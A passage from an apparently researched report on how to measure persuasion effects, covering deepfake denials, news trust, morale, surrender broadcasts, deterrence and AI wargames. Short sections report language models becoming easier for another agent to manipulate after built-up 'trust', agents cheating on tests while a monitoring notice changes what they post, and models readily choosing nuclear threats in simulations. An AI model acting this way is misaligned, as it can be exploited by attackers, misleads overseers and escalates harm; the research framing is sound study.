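A test containing only false claims would miss this harm, because the politician benefits when people reject a true claim. In the last experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no response from the politician believed he or she had made the remarks, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who saw a denial. Earlier experiments asked vaguer questions about belief and found no clear change. Some people may support a politician more after a denial without believing it.

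Fears about fakes may also explain little of the gain. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologizing did. It raised support by only 0.06 more than a simple denial, which helped politicians long before AI, and that difference could be due to chance.

People's trust in the media did not fall when politicians called reporting misinformation instead of staying silent. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after these claims than after an apology, but an apology confirms the reporting and may have raised trust. In the groups where politicians stayed silent, between 23 and 33 percent of people trusted the media, which left limited room for a fall. A single denial may also affect trust less than years of denials.

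Video may no longer be such strong protection. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of an American politician slurring a speech (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Those who read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. They also thought it more likely that someone had manipulated the video. But the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so the lie may have helped or the apology may have hurt. Doubts about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings, and trust in the media again did not change.

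Falsely claiming that evidence is fake can help a liar even if nobody believes the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses international criminal trials, in which a commander might claim that a recording of him giving an unlawful order was made with a cloned voice. The claim can help him procedurally even if the judges eventually reject it. Honest politicians may not benefit in the same way from correctly calling a video fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, in which fake videos damaged a politician's reputation even among viewers who recognised them as fake.

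### Readers who trust a newspaper less and read it more

The best evidence on how stated trust and reliance diverge comes from a field experiment at *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026) gave 17,199 readers one of two picture quizzes. Readers asked to pick out AI-generated images got only 28 percent of the answers right, while those asked where real photographs came from got 88 percent right.

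The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered stated trust in every outlet and platform listed, from *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself to TikTok, by around 0.05 standard deviations each. The researchers also tracked about 6,000 of the readers on the newspaper's site. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited 2.5 percent more often than the others. Five months later, their subscription rate was 1.1 percentage points higher, which means about a third fewer cancellations.

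Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers choose sources by how much error they expect. Suppose AI fakes add four units of error to a social network but only one to a newspaper that checks its pictures. Both become less reliable, so trust in both falls. But the newspaper's advantage grows by three units, which gives readers more reason to use it.

The experiment tests only part of the explanation, because it tracked visits to one newspaper and can't show whether readers used social media less. About 94 percent of the participants were subscribers, and the extra visits came from people who already read the newspaper heavily. Someone who trusts no news outlet might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news altogether.

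A hostile campaign would probably attack a particular institution rather than warn people about images in general. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, used three language models to write 134,136 attacks on 972 press releases from ten American defence, intelligence and research agencies. They analysed the moral language of the attacks but did not show them to readers, so the dataset is evidence that such attacks are easy to produce but not that they lower trust. A study could begin to test their effect on trust by showing them to a random half of a sample, then measuring both stated trust in the agency and use of its information.

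### When people are right to lose trust

People can be right to lose trust. In the quiz experiment described earlier, they had good reason to become less willing to follow Claude after it had argued for wrong answers. The readers who failed to spot AI images also learned something true about their own abilities.

Whether general suspicion makes people more or less accurate depends on how much of what they see is false. In the example above, people go from accepting 80 percent of true items and rejecting 60 percent of false ones to the reverse. If nine in ten items are true, their overall accuracy falls:

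before: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%

after: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62%

If only one in ten is true, the figures swap and suspicion works better than trust. The two work equally well when half are true. Tulin and colleagues cite estimates that the vast majority of the news people ordinarily see is accurate, so general suspicion would lead them to reject mostly true news. But they note that more scepticism may be sensible in a crisis, when falsehoods are common. One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. For example, ignoring a true flood warning is usually worse than believing a false one.

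A campaign can mislead people about a source even if everything it says is true. Suppose a newspaper gets 2 percent of its stories wrong and a reader guesses 5 percent. A chatbot lists ten real errors, and the reader's guess rises to 20 percent. She now trusts the newspaper less, but her estimate is further from its actual record. Asking people to estimate the error rates of reliable and unreliable sources before and after a conversation would help show whether they are learning or being misled. If they are learning, their estimates should move closer to each source's record.

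### Trust between language models

Companies increasingly have language models work together as agents, so one model's messages can influence another. Buyl and colleagues studied trust between two copies of the same model, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. They tried to build trust through friendly small talk, scripts of earlier friendly exchanges, and instructions describing an existing relationship.

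They then measured trust using an 18-question scale for couples, investment games with imaginary sums of up to $100,000, and a test of whether a model would change its answer to a contested question after reading a counterargument. The counterargument was the same whether or not the models had built up trust first.

All the methods of building trust made the models easier to persuade on average, but correlations between the three types of measure ranged from low to strongly negative across about two dozen variants of these methods. For example, combining small talk with instructions to trust the other model increased persuasion the most but had the worst results in the investment games. A developer who relied on the questionnaire could therefore miss a model's vulnerability to a malicious agent.

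It is unclear whether these tests measure trust in the human sense. The models had no money to lose, and Buyl and colleagues suspect that high questionnaire scores mainly reflect sycophancy. For security, the change in answers matters more than whether it counts as trust, because an attacker could exploit it either way.

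## Morale and the will to continue

Morale is the willingness of a person or group to keep up effort towards a shared goal under hardship. Losing trust in commanders, organisers or comrades can make people give up on something difficult, such as a strike, an election campaign or a war, whereas someone who loses trust in a newspaper may only switch to another one.

A soldier may believe that his country is right to fight. But after a year at the front, he expects the next attack to fail like the last three, thinks nothing he does will change this, and starts looking for a way home. If he were asked in a survey how just the war was, he would give the same answer as on the day he enlisted. The canvasser who stayed at home after hearing about the rival party's plans is a milder case of lost morale.

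Morale differs from mood, which is how someone feels at the moment. A soldier can be frightened and miserable but still go on patrol, or cheerful because he has decided to desert. Morale also differs from confidence in winning. Some people who expect to lose a war keep fighting for the sake of those beside them. Confidence can also make people relax, which may be why the party supporters knocked on fewer doors after good news about their own side's plans. Researchers studying morale therefore have to measure effort and ask separately about mood, agreement with the cause and expectations of success.

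### How armies judge morale

Interviews with prisoners are the most direct source on an enemy's morale. Interrogators can ask prisoners why they stopped fighting, what they had read and what their units talked about. But prisoners who gave up may have had unusually low morale, and interrogators can't interview the soldiers who are still fighting. Prisoners also have good reason to tell their captors that the leaflets were persuasive, a demand effect with far higher stakes than in a laboratory.

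Counts of surrenders and desertions record what soldiers do, but they leave out the soldier who stays with his unit and avoids every patrol he can. They also depend on opportunity and fear of punishment, so a rise may mean only that leaving has become easier.

An army can survey its own units repeatedly and notice a decline in morale before anyone leaves. Soldiers may not answer honestly if they think their officers will read the answers, and the army can't survey enemy troops.

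In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Special Operations*, a RAND report for the US Army, Robinson, Egel and Brown (2019) suggest further indicators for judging an allied force, including voluntary recruitment, interviews with the force's trainers, and whether it keeps up the pace of its operations despite casualties. The last is closest to the definition of morale because it records effort under hardship, although strict orders can also keep up the pace for a while. For enemy forces, Robinson and colleagues look at desertion and intelligence reports on the will to fight. They warn against judging success by enemy losses alone, since an enemy may recruit replacements.

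### Leaflets dropped and soldiers who gave up

Military planners distinguish between measures of performance, which record what a force did, and measures of effectiveness, which record what changed as a result. In a campaign urging enemy soldiers to surrender, the number of leaflets dropped measures performance, and the number of soldiers who surrendered measures effectiveness.

Military teams often confuse activity with effectiveness, according to *Falling Short in Measures of Effectiveness* (Holzmann and O'Connell, 2016). In its example, a team hands out 500 handbills in each of two cities every Wednesday for four weeks, asking people to report crimes to an emergency number. The team then reports the 4,000 handbills as evidence of effectiveness, though it could have handed them all out without anyone reading one or making a call.

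RAND's *Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade* (Paul, 2017) gives a worked example of better assessment, set in an invented country, Takanwei. An international force wants to deny safe havens to an insurgent group, partly by urging residents to report insurgents to a telephone tip line. The planners start with the result they want and work backwards to the messages, patrols and staff they need. They then choose what to count at each step. For the tip line, they count how many tips arrive each week, how many the intelligence staff can confirm, and how many confirmed tips lead to action, such as an arrest.

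Paul also has the planners record where the insurgents are before the campaign starts and keep checking afterwards. They need the baseline to tell whether anything has changed. They also need to check neighbouring areas repeatedly, because otherwise they might count the campaign as a success when the insurgents had only moved there.

An earlier RAND handbook with the same main title, by Paul, Yeats and colleagues (2015), describes a real tip line that shows why the later counts matter. After a few months the line was receiving many calls, and its organisers considered it a success. But nobody had arranged to check the tips or pass them on, so staff just wrote them in a logbook.

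The handbook also distinguishes two reasons why a campaign may fail. Suppose an army drops surrender leaflets and nobody surrenders. If the wind blew the leaflets into a lake, the programme failed and the idea behind it remains untested. If the soldiers read the leaflets, believed them and stayed where they were, the theory failed. Because the number of surrenders is zero in both cases, the army also needs to measure the steps between the drop and surrender, such as whether captured soldiers had seen a leaflet and understood how to surrender safely. Paul and colleagues therefore advise against sorting every measure into only two categories. They recommend making behaviour change the final objective and treating attitude changes as intermediate steps that planners should test rather than assume.

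### Fighting for the squad

The best-known account of soldiers who resisted such appeals is a 1948 article on the German army by the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz. Both had worked in Allied intelligence during the war, and they drew heavily on interviews with prisoners. They concluded that most German units kept fighting when defeat was close because an ordinary soldier fought mainly for his primary group, the small circle of men he ate, slept and faced danger with, and only secondarily for Nazi ideology. As long as the group held together and met his basic needs, Allied propaganda against the ideology had little effect. He became more likely to surrender once the group had broken up.

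The historian Omer Bartov later objected that casualties on the Eastern Front destroyed these small groups faster than they could form, yet the units fought on. He gave more weight to ideology and brutal discipline. The two accounts draw on evidence from different fronts, and both may be partly right.

If Shils and Janowitz are even partly right, tests of ideological persuasion are a poor guide to effects on morale. Suppose one chatbot lowers soldiers' support for a war from 80 to 60 on a 100-point scale, but they all stay with their squads. Another leaves their support at 80 but convinces each of them that the others are about to desert, so several desert first. The first chatbot would look more dangerous on an attitude test. Researchers would have to ask soldiers whether they expected their comrades to stay, and whether they could count on them for help, to detect the second chatbot's influence.

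### Would they have surrendered anyway?

Even an accurate count of surrenders doesn't show what caused them. Soldiers who surrender after reading a leaflet may have done so because they were losing, and an army has the most reason to drop leaflets when the enemy is already close to collapse.

Suppose that four rebels surrender in each of two valleys in one year. A radio station then starts broadcasting appeals to surrender, but a ridge blocks the signal from one valley. The rebels are also losing the war. The next year, nine surrender in the valley with the signal and seven in the valley without it.

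effect of the broadcasts = (9 − 4) − (7 − 4) = 2

The second valley suggests that three of the five extra surrenders in the first valley would have happened without the radio. This comparison is a natural experiment because, although nobody assigned the valleys at random, the ridge separated them in a way that had nothing to do with the rebels' morale.

In *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) used this idea to study the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that formed in Uganda in the late 1980s and became notorious for abducting children to use as soldiers. A military offensive in 2008 scattered the group across remote parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. Local radio stations, with help from the United Nations and charities, broadcast messages urging its members to come home. Former fighters described their new lives,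 parents promised forgiveness, and presenters explained how to surrender safely and told listeners that an amnesty was available.

Organisers may have put stations where the LRA was most active, so comparing places with and without a station would be misleading. To address this, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018), in a working-paper version of their study, divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres across and surveyed station managers. They calculated how much messaging reached each square in each year from 2008 to 2015, accounting for hills that block FM signals. Nineteen stations broadcast the messages during that time, and some squares received more than one. The analysis followed each square over time, so fixed differences between squares, such as remoteness, could not produce the result. As a check, the researchers placed imaginary stations at random on the map and found that "exposure"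 to them had no effect.

*Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published results, reports that the broadcasts accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who returned, or about 14 percent, and prevented roughly 1,151 deaths. An extra 20 minutes of messages a day reduced attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by 1 percent. The working paper had attributed 520 returnees and at least 2,222 prevented deaths to the broadcasts. The published estimates are about half as large, so the size of the effect is less certain than whether the broadcasts worked.

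The campaign group Invisible Children (2014), which helped to expand the broadcasts, called its messages proven because 89 percent of returnees described them as influential. In a separate survey by Armand and colleagues in Congo, 67 percent of former fighters said the broadcasts had influenced their decision to return. These figures are consistent with the 14 percent, which includes only returns that would not have happened without the radio. A fighter who had already decided to escape could truthfully call a broadcast influential because it told him where to go.

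The 14 percent could also be too low. In the same survey, 94 percent had heard other members of the group discussing the broadcasts. If news of the amnesty reached squares without a signal, some people there will have left because of the radio too, so comparing the two kinds of square would understate its effect.

It is less clear that the broadcasts lowered morale. Armand and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate new beliefs, such as learning that the amnesty was real, from a change in what fighters wanted. Many members were captives who may have wanted to leave since they were abducted, and the broadcasts gave them a way to do so. Ross observes in *Demobilization as Defection, and Other Thoughts on Blurring Categories in Conflict* that around 2011 people working on the conflict began to call those who escaped "defectors" as well as "returnees". Calling an escaped captive a defector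 implies that the person had lost faith in the cause.

Circumstances outside the group also changed the broadcasts' effect, which was larger when cotton prices were high and smaller when peanut prices were high. The researchers could not establish exactly why, but a good price for a crop that small farmers grow may make civilian life more attractive. If so, the same message to the same fighters could produce different numbers of returns in different years without being more or less persuasive.

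### Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project

Ukraine's military intelligence service has run a project called "I Want to Live" since September 2022 to encourage Russian soldiers to surrender. Peter Schrijver, a researcher affiliated with the Netherlands Defence Academy, describes it in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. The project explains how to surrender, promises humane treatment, and publishes videos of prisoners who say their captors treated them well. Soldiers can make contact through a hotline, messaging apps or a chatbot, and Ukrainian psychologists and analysts talk with them individually.

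| What the project counted | Figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits by January 2024 | Over 48 million | How many visitors were soldiers |
| Views of one Telegram message by 15 August 2024 | 1.6 million | Whether it changed what any soldier did |
| Requests through all channels by mid-August 2024 | Almost 40,000 | How many came from soldiers, and how many were serious |
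| Surrenders by June 2024 | Over 300 | How many would have happened anyway |

The visits and views measure exposure. The requests come closer to measuring intentions, but some came from civilians who feared that Russia would call them up. Only the surrenders measure effectiveness. In June 2024 there was about one surrender for every 87 requests. This is not a success rate, because the requests include those from civilians and from soldiers who may have had no safe chance to cross the front line.

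In August 2024, the project's staff reported that requests had risen by a third during the first week of Ukraine's offensive in the Russian region of Kursk. On the day the offensive began, Russian soldiers there received messages urging them to surrender, so the effect of the messages on requests can't be separated from that of the attack. Some people may have written because of the messages, while others may have feared encirclement or a new round of conscription and would have looked for a way out without any prompting.

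The surrender count may also be too low. A soldier might watch one of the videos, decide that captivity is survivable, and surrender a month later without contacting the project. Schrijver argues that the project is eroding cohesion in the Russian army. This is plausible, but none of these figures can establish it. Researchers could get stronger evidence by sending the same appeal to different sectors of the front in random order and comparing surrenders in sectors that had received it with those in sectors that had not yet received it.

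Some of the messages fit Shils and Janowitz's account better than an ideological appeal would. One told regular Russian troops that the Chechen units guarding their flanks would abandon them to avoid capture. A soldier could believe this without changing his mind about the war.

### What an AI evaluation could measure

No ethics board should allow researchers to test an AI system by trying to break the will of people in real danger. But people also need morale for long, dull work with others, and researchers can study that at low risk. The clicking task in the petition experiments resembled this kind of work, but participants did it alone and for only a few minutes, so it could not measure whether a group would keep going.

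In a fuller test, researchers could recruit teams of five to transcribe old documents for a charity in 12 short sessions over four weeks. Each participant would talk with a chatbot before every session. The chatbot would discuss a neutral subject with some teams, encourage others to continue, and raise doubts in the rest about whether their work made a difference. Researchers would mainly measure how many sessions people attended and how much they transcribed. They would also use short surveys to measure mood, support for the charity, expected success and trust in teammates. If people attended an average of nine sessions in the neutral teams but seven in the teams exposed to doubts, while average support for the charity was 80 out of 100 in both, the chatbot would have reduced people's effort without changing their opinion of the cause.

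Researchers would have to assign whole teams to a chatbot, because one discouraged member can discourage the others. Teammates also tend to behave alike, so each additional member provides less information than a stranger would. If the correlation between teammates' attendance is 0.2, then

design effect = 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

and 200 teams of five provide about as much information as 1,000/1.8, or 556, people working separately.

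A test of morale measures whether people give up on the task, while in most experiments dropping out is a nuisance that can bias the result. Researchers still need survey answers from those who give up, so they should pay people for completing the surveys whether or not they keep transcribing.

The discouraging version raises the main ethical problem, even with low stakes. Researchers could limit this version to true statements, as the canvassing experiments did. They could also exclude people with depression, explain the study's purpose afterwards, and pay someone to finish the transcription so that the charity loses nothing.

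Volunteering and voting would be more realistic outcomes to measure. A charity can record who turns up for a shift, and public records in the United States show whether a registered voter voted, though not for whom. Researchers could ethically test whether a chatbot increases attendance or turnout, but talking real people out of voting would do the harm that the test is meant to prevent. An increase is also weak evidence that the same model could cause a decrease, because a reminder can help people who would have forgotten to vote, but there is no equally simple way to make someone forget.

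Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week experiment in 2025 that is a useful model for repeated measurement. They randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voice modes, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They asked participants to use it every day, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The experiment did not measure morale, but the same approach could track effort and mood long enough to distinguish a bad day from a lasting decline.

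In the experiment, people who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so their heavy use may have been a cause of their loneliness or a result of it. In a morale study, people whose morale was falling might likewise talk to the chatbot more, or stop talking to it. To find out whether longer contact does more damage, researchers would have to randomly assign the amount of contact as well as what the chatbot says.

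## Deterrence

Deterrence is getting someone not to act by changing the harm or benefit they expect from acting. It differs from a loss of morale, which also ends in inaction. A striker who loses morale goes back to work because carrying on seems pointless, while a deterred burglar still wants to rob the jeweller's shop but expects the police to catch him.

Deterrence by punishment raises the expected penalty for an act, as when a jewelry shop puts up a sign saying that police patrol the street every hour. Deterrence by denial lowers the expected chance of success, as when the sign says that the jewels are kept in a bank vault overnight. A burglar might also stay away because someone has convinced him that stealing is wrong, which is moral persuasion rather than deterrence. Most people who walk past the shop have no interest in robbing it. The shop is untouched in every case, and the difference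 appears only if the patrols stop or the jewels are left in the shop overnight, when a deterred burglar may return but one who now thinks stealing is wrong will not.

### Who changes their behaviour

In the simplest model of deterrence by punishment, a person acts if

B > q × C

where B is the gain from the act, q is the chance of punishment as the person sees it, and C is the cost of the punishment. Suppose C is 100 and a message raises q from 0.2 to 0.4. The expected punishment rises from 20 to 40.

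| Gain from the act (B) | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Does not act | Does not act |
| 30 | Acts | Does not act |
| 60 | Acts | Acts |

All three people now think punishment is twice as likely, but only the person with a gain of 30 is deterred. The person with a gain of 10 would not have acted anyway, and the person with a gain of 60 still acts. The change in belief affects behaviour only for people whose gains lie between 20 and 40.

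A survey of beliefs therefore cannot measure deterrence on its own. If 100 people have gains spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 80 would act before the message and 60 after it. If half have gains of 10 and half have gains of 60, the message deters nobody, but the survey would record the same change in q for both audiences.

Deterrence by denial adds p, the person's estimate of the chance that the act will succeed. They act if p × B > q × C, where B is the gain from success and q × C is the expected punishment. Someone with a gain of 30 and an expected punishment of 20 will act if they are certain of success. If a message convinces them that the chance is only 50%, their expected gain falls to 15 and they won't act. Moral persuasion lowers B, because someone who would feel guilty gains less from the act.

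In the model, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites the criminologist Daniel Nagin's finding that real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. A warning about long prison sentences may therefore have less effect than the model implies.

### Non-events and selection effects

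A successful threat is hard to measure because the act it prevents never happens. If a shop with a warning sign goes a year without a burglary, the sign may have deterred ten burglars or none. The best way to find out is to put up signs at a random half of a group of similar shops and compare burglary rates between the two halves.

Governments choose when to issue threats, and the threats that other governments test are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 100 governments would each gain from attacking a neighbour, with gains spread evenly from 1 to 100. A powerful ally has promised to defend the neighbours, which puts the expected loss from an attack at 40. Forty governments do nothing, and the other 60 mobilise their troops. The ally then repeats its threat more forcefully, the expected loss rises to 50, and ten of the 60 back down. A historian who studied only the 60 crises would conclude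 that threats worked 17 percent of the time, although they prevented 50 of the 100 attacks.

In 1989, the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal argued that case studies exaggerated how often threats fail, because much of that research examined crises, in which deterrence had already partly failed. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who had written some of the best-known case studies, replied that successes are very hard to identify, since a government that stays quiet may never have intended to attack. They also thought that close study of individual crises reveals things that a theory of rational calculation leaves out, such as leaders who misread a clear threat or felt that trouble at home gave them no choice. Both sides can be right, since studying crises is a good way to learn how threats fail but a poor way to learn how often they work.

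James Fearon showed that selection can make strong threats look weak. If everyone knows that an ally cares deeply about a country, only an unusually determined government will challenge that country. Threats from committed allies may then fail more often during crises than threats from less committed ones, although the commitment prevents many crises from starting.

The record of nuclear crises is even more limited. Every crisis between great powers since 1945 has ended without nuclear use, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) raises the possibility that this reflects survivorship bias, and that the reluctance to use nuclear weapons may be more fragile than it looks.

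### Warning banners for computer intruders

Researchers can run randomised experiments on threats when the offences are small and frequent. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up decoy computers at a large American university and waited for people to break in. They randomly assigned intruders to a computer with or without a warning banner. The banner said that the university monitored the system and might pass evidence to the police, and that unauthorised users could face criminal penalties.

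One of these experiments recorded 971 intrusions on 86 computers, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of crime-prevention programmes. Intruders who saw the banner were no more likely to leave within five seconds. They did not come back less often either. Computers with the banner averaged about 12 intrusions, compared with 10 for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their visits were shorter. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders carry on but adjust their behaviour to lower the risk of being caught. A shorter visit is not necessarily less harmful, because an intruder may need only a few moments to install a way back in.

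Two later randomised trials were less encouraging. In one, with 660 compromised computers, a short notice about surveillance did not affect whether intruders typed commands on their first visit or came back. In the other, with 502 computers, a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions. CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective".

According to the abstract of the 2014 paper, the banner shortened repeat visits less on computers with a large bandwidth, which are presumably worth more to an intruder. This would fit the model, in which a higher B should make people harder to deter. However, CrimeSolutions reports that the computers' specifications made no significant difference, so the support is weak.

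Everyone who saw a banner had already broken into a decoy. People deterred by the law itself never got that far, so these trials measure the effect of a warning shown after a break-in, not the effect of laws against hacking. Some of the intruders may have been automated programs, which would not have read the banner. None of the warnings used AI.

### Police adverts and shutdowns

Illegal websites known as booters sell denial-of-service attacks for $10 to $20 a month. These attacks flood a target with traffic until its internet connection or website stops working. Many targets are other people playing online games. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google search adverts warning young people who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. The adverts were ordinary text and did not involve AI.

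Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, compared attacks on targets in Britain with attacks on targets in the United States, where the adverts did not appear. Attacks rose in both countries during 2017, with slopes of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States on a common scale. During the campaign, the American slope increased to 6.8, while the British slope fell to −0.1. British attacks began to rise again a few months after the adverts stopped.

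The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because the police did not choose the country at random and other events happened at the same time. In the week before Christmas 2017, for example, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old over a well-known booter. That probably does not explain why attacks stayed flat for six months, since the drop in British attacks after the sentencing lasted only about three weeks. The data also record the location of victims, not attackers, so the comparison assumes that British attackers mostly chose British targets.

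Booter users widely believed that the attacks were harmless and effectively legal. Collier and colleagues argue that the adverts undermined this belief among people who had not yet started, rather than making users weigh up the risk of punishment. That would make the effect partly moral persuasion. But a teenager who learns that something is a crime may also realise for the first time that the police could come to his door, which raises q. Attack counts cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could have surveyed people who had seen the adverts, asking separately about the risk of arrest and the wrongness of the act.

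The same study found that attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks after the FBI seized 15 booter web addresses and announced three arrests in December 2018. Some of this fall may have been deterrence by denial, if customers stopped looking for booters because they expected to find none that worked. Other customers will have looked for a booter and found it gone, which is prevention rather than deterrence.

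Attempts to deter attacks can also provoke them. After Dutch police led an operation against a large booter called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell in several countries, but those on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. Collier and colleagues attribute the increase to reprisals.

### Warnings about illegal searches

In Britain, the pornography site Pornhub shows a warning to anyone whose search terms suggest they are looking for child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a chatbot called reThink, which told people that such material is illegal and directed them to a confidential helpline. The chatbot's developers wrote its replies in advance, and about 80 percent of users clicked buttons instead of typing. Because the chatbot did not use generative AI, its results provide little evidence of what a modern language model could do.

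*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that almost 82 percent of sessions with a warning contained only one warning. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so this figure doesn't show how often the warning deterred further searches. If 75 percent of these sessions would have included only one search that triggered a warning anyway, the warning stopped further searches in only about 7 percent of them. Some of the search terms were also ambiguous, so some people who saw the warning may not have been looking for illegal material.

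A comparison of three Julys is more informative:

| Month | What people saw | Searches that triggered a warning, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 101 |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 80 |
| July 2023 | Warning, with the chatbot switched off for most of the month | 88 |

Searches fell after the chatbot arrived and were somewhat higher when it was off, as one would expect if the chatbot deterred people. But searches were also declining over the whole period, and the site had changed the wording of the warning twice shortly before July 2023. Nobody knows how many people moved to another site. Scanlan and colleagues counted sessions rather than people, so they could not follow anyone who cleared their browsing history and came back.

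*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording of warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for the Tor network, which hides its users' locations. For 70 days in late 2025, people who entered banned search terms saw either a neutral notice about a self-help programme or one of eight fixed messages that mentioned arrest, harm to children, the person's ability to change, or shame and anxiety. On seven of those days, the site chose the message at random for each search.

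Every message led more people to click through to help than the neutral notice did. The most effective one, on harm to children, raised the share from about 12 to 20 percent. However, the wording had no detectable effect on how often people entered banned terms. The messages led more people to look at a source of help, but measuring only clicks could have made this look like deterrence. The study may still have missed some deterrence, because Ahmia does not track individuals and people see the warning only after they have searched.

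Threats of arrest are also less believable on Tor, where the police can rarely trace a user. If a message leaves q close to zero, the expected penalty is small even when the punishment is severe. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe earlier experiments on the ordinary web, in which researchers set up decoy sites offering borderline or illegal pornography. Warnings that mentioned tracing or the police deterred significantly more people than no warning, while messages about harm had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. This is some of the best evidence that the fear of detection changes behaviour. But messages offering confidential therapy worked about as well in related experiments, so part of the effect may come from interrupting people.

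### Warnings from AI and to AI

Dominik Bär and colleagues tested whether warnings deter online hate better when a language model tailors them to the recipient. Their 2024 field experiment on the social network X included more than 2,600 people who had posted hateful messages. A standard reply warning about the consequences of online abuse reduced hateful behaviour, but a warning tailored to the person's post did not and may have made it worse. One possible reason is that people see a standard warning as an official notice and a tailored reply as the start of an argument.

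That is a single experiment with models less capable than today's, and the consequences mentioned were mild compared with arrest. The result is still a reason not to assume that AI's advantage in attitude experiments carries over to threats. A long message full of facts may change someone's opinion of a policy, but a threat's effect also depends on whether the sender can carry it out.

Warnings can also be addressed to AI agents. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), researchers told some agents that a human auditor reviewed their group chat. The notice doubled the number of posts about the agents' own tasks, and most of those posts reported a problem with a test. Cheating was slightly less common with the notice, but the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory. They suggest that the notice made the chat look like an official place to report problems. A developer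 who read only the chat could mistake the extra posts for better compliance.

### Wargames

Researchers use wargames to study threats between nuclear powers because nobody can run a randomised trial of real ones. Players act as leaders or their advisers in an invented crisis.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which 107 national security experts formed 21 teams to advise the American president on a confrontation with China near Taiwan. The teams first decided when American ships could open fire. An autonomous weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams recommended what to do next. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight.

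In a later version of the paper, with 214 experts in 48 teams, Lamparth and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on ten and the newer GPT-4o on nine, so a more capable model was not a better stand-in for the experts. Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or that every player was an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change their choices. This matters for deterrence because a threat should affect people differently depending on how much they want to act.

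The game did not test deterrence. The nearest thing to a threat was China's reaction to the misfire, which the researchers varied at random between seeking escalation and preserving the status quo. This reaction affected what both the experts and the models chose. To test a deterrent message, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the teams and compare how many in each half attacked.

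Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from signalling to actual strikes, and Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But there is no comparison rate for otherwise similar turns without a nuclear move, so the figure doesn't show whether the threats made de-escalation more or less likely. A model may also be more likely to make a nuclear threat when its opponent is already determined to fight, which would lower the figure whether or not threats deter.

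In a simulation, unlike in history, a researcher could replay the same turn of a game many times, with and without the threat, and count how often the opponent attacks.

Many repetitions would be necessary because models are inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios and asked every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the questions in the escalation scenarios. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent for one model to 23 percent for another, so a threat that appears to deter one model may not deter another. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The models may be reproducing what people have written about North Korea rather than predicting what its leaders would do.

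Neither experts nor models lose anything real when a war game goes badly. Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human players know that nobody will die, and they may also choose the answer that looks most professional to their colleagues.

Games are therefore better for testing how people understand a threat than for testing whether it would stop them. Researchers can ask players before and after a message how likely they think retaliation is, and whether they read a warning as a bluff or as preparation to attack. If experts misread a message in a calm room, leaders under pressure could well misread it too. A game can show whether a message raised q, but players don't face the real B and C. They might be more willing to attack than they are in the game if their country's survival were at stake,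 or less willing if their families lived in the target cities.

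## Stand-in measures for outcomes that cannot be tested directly

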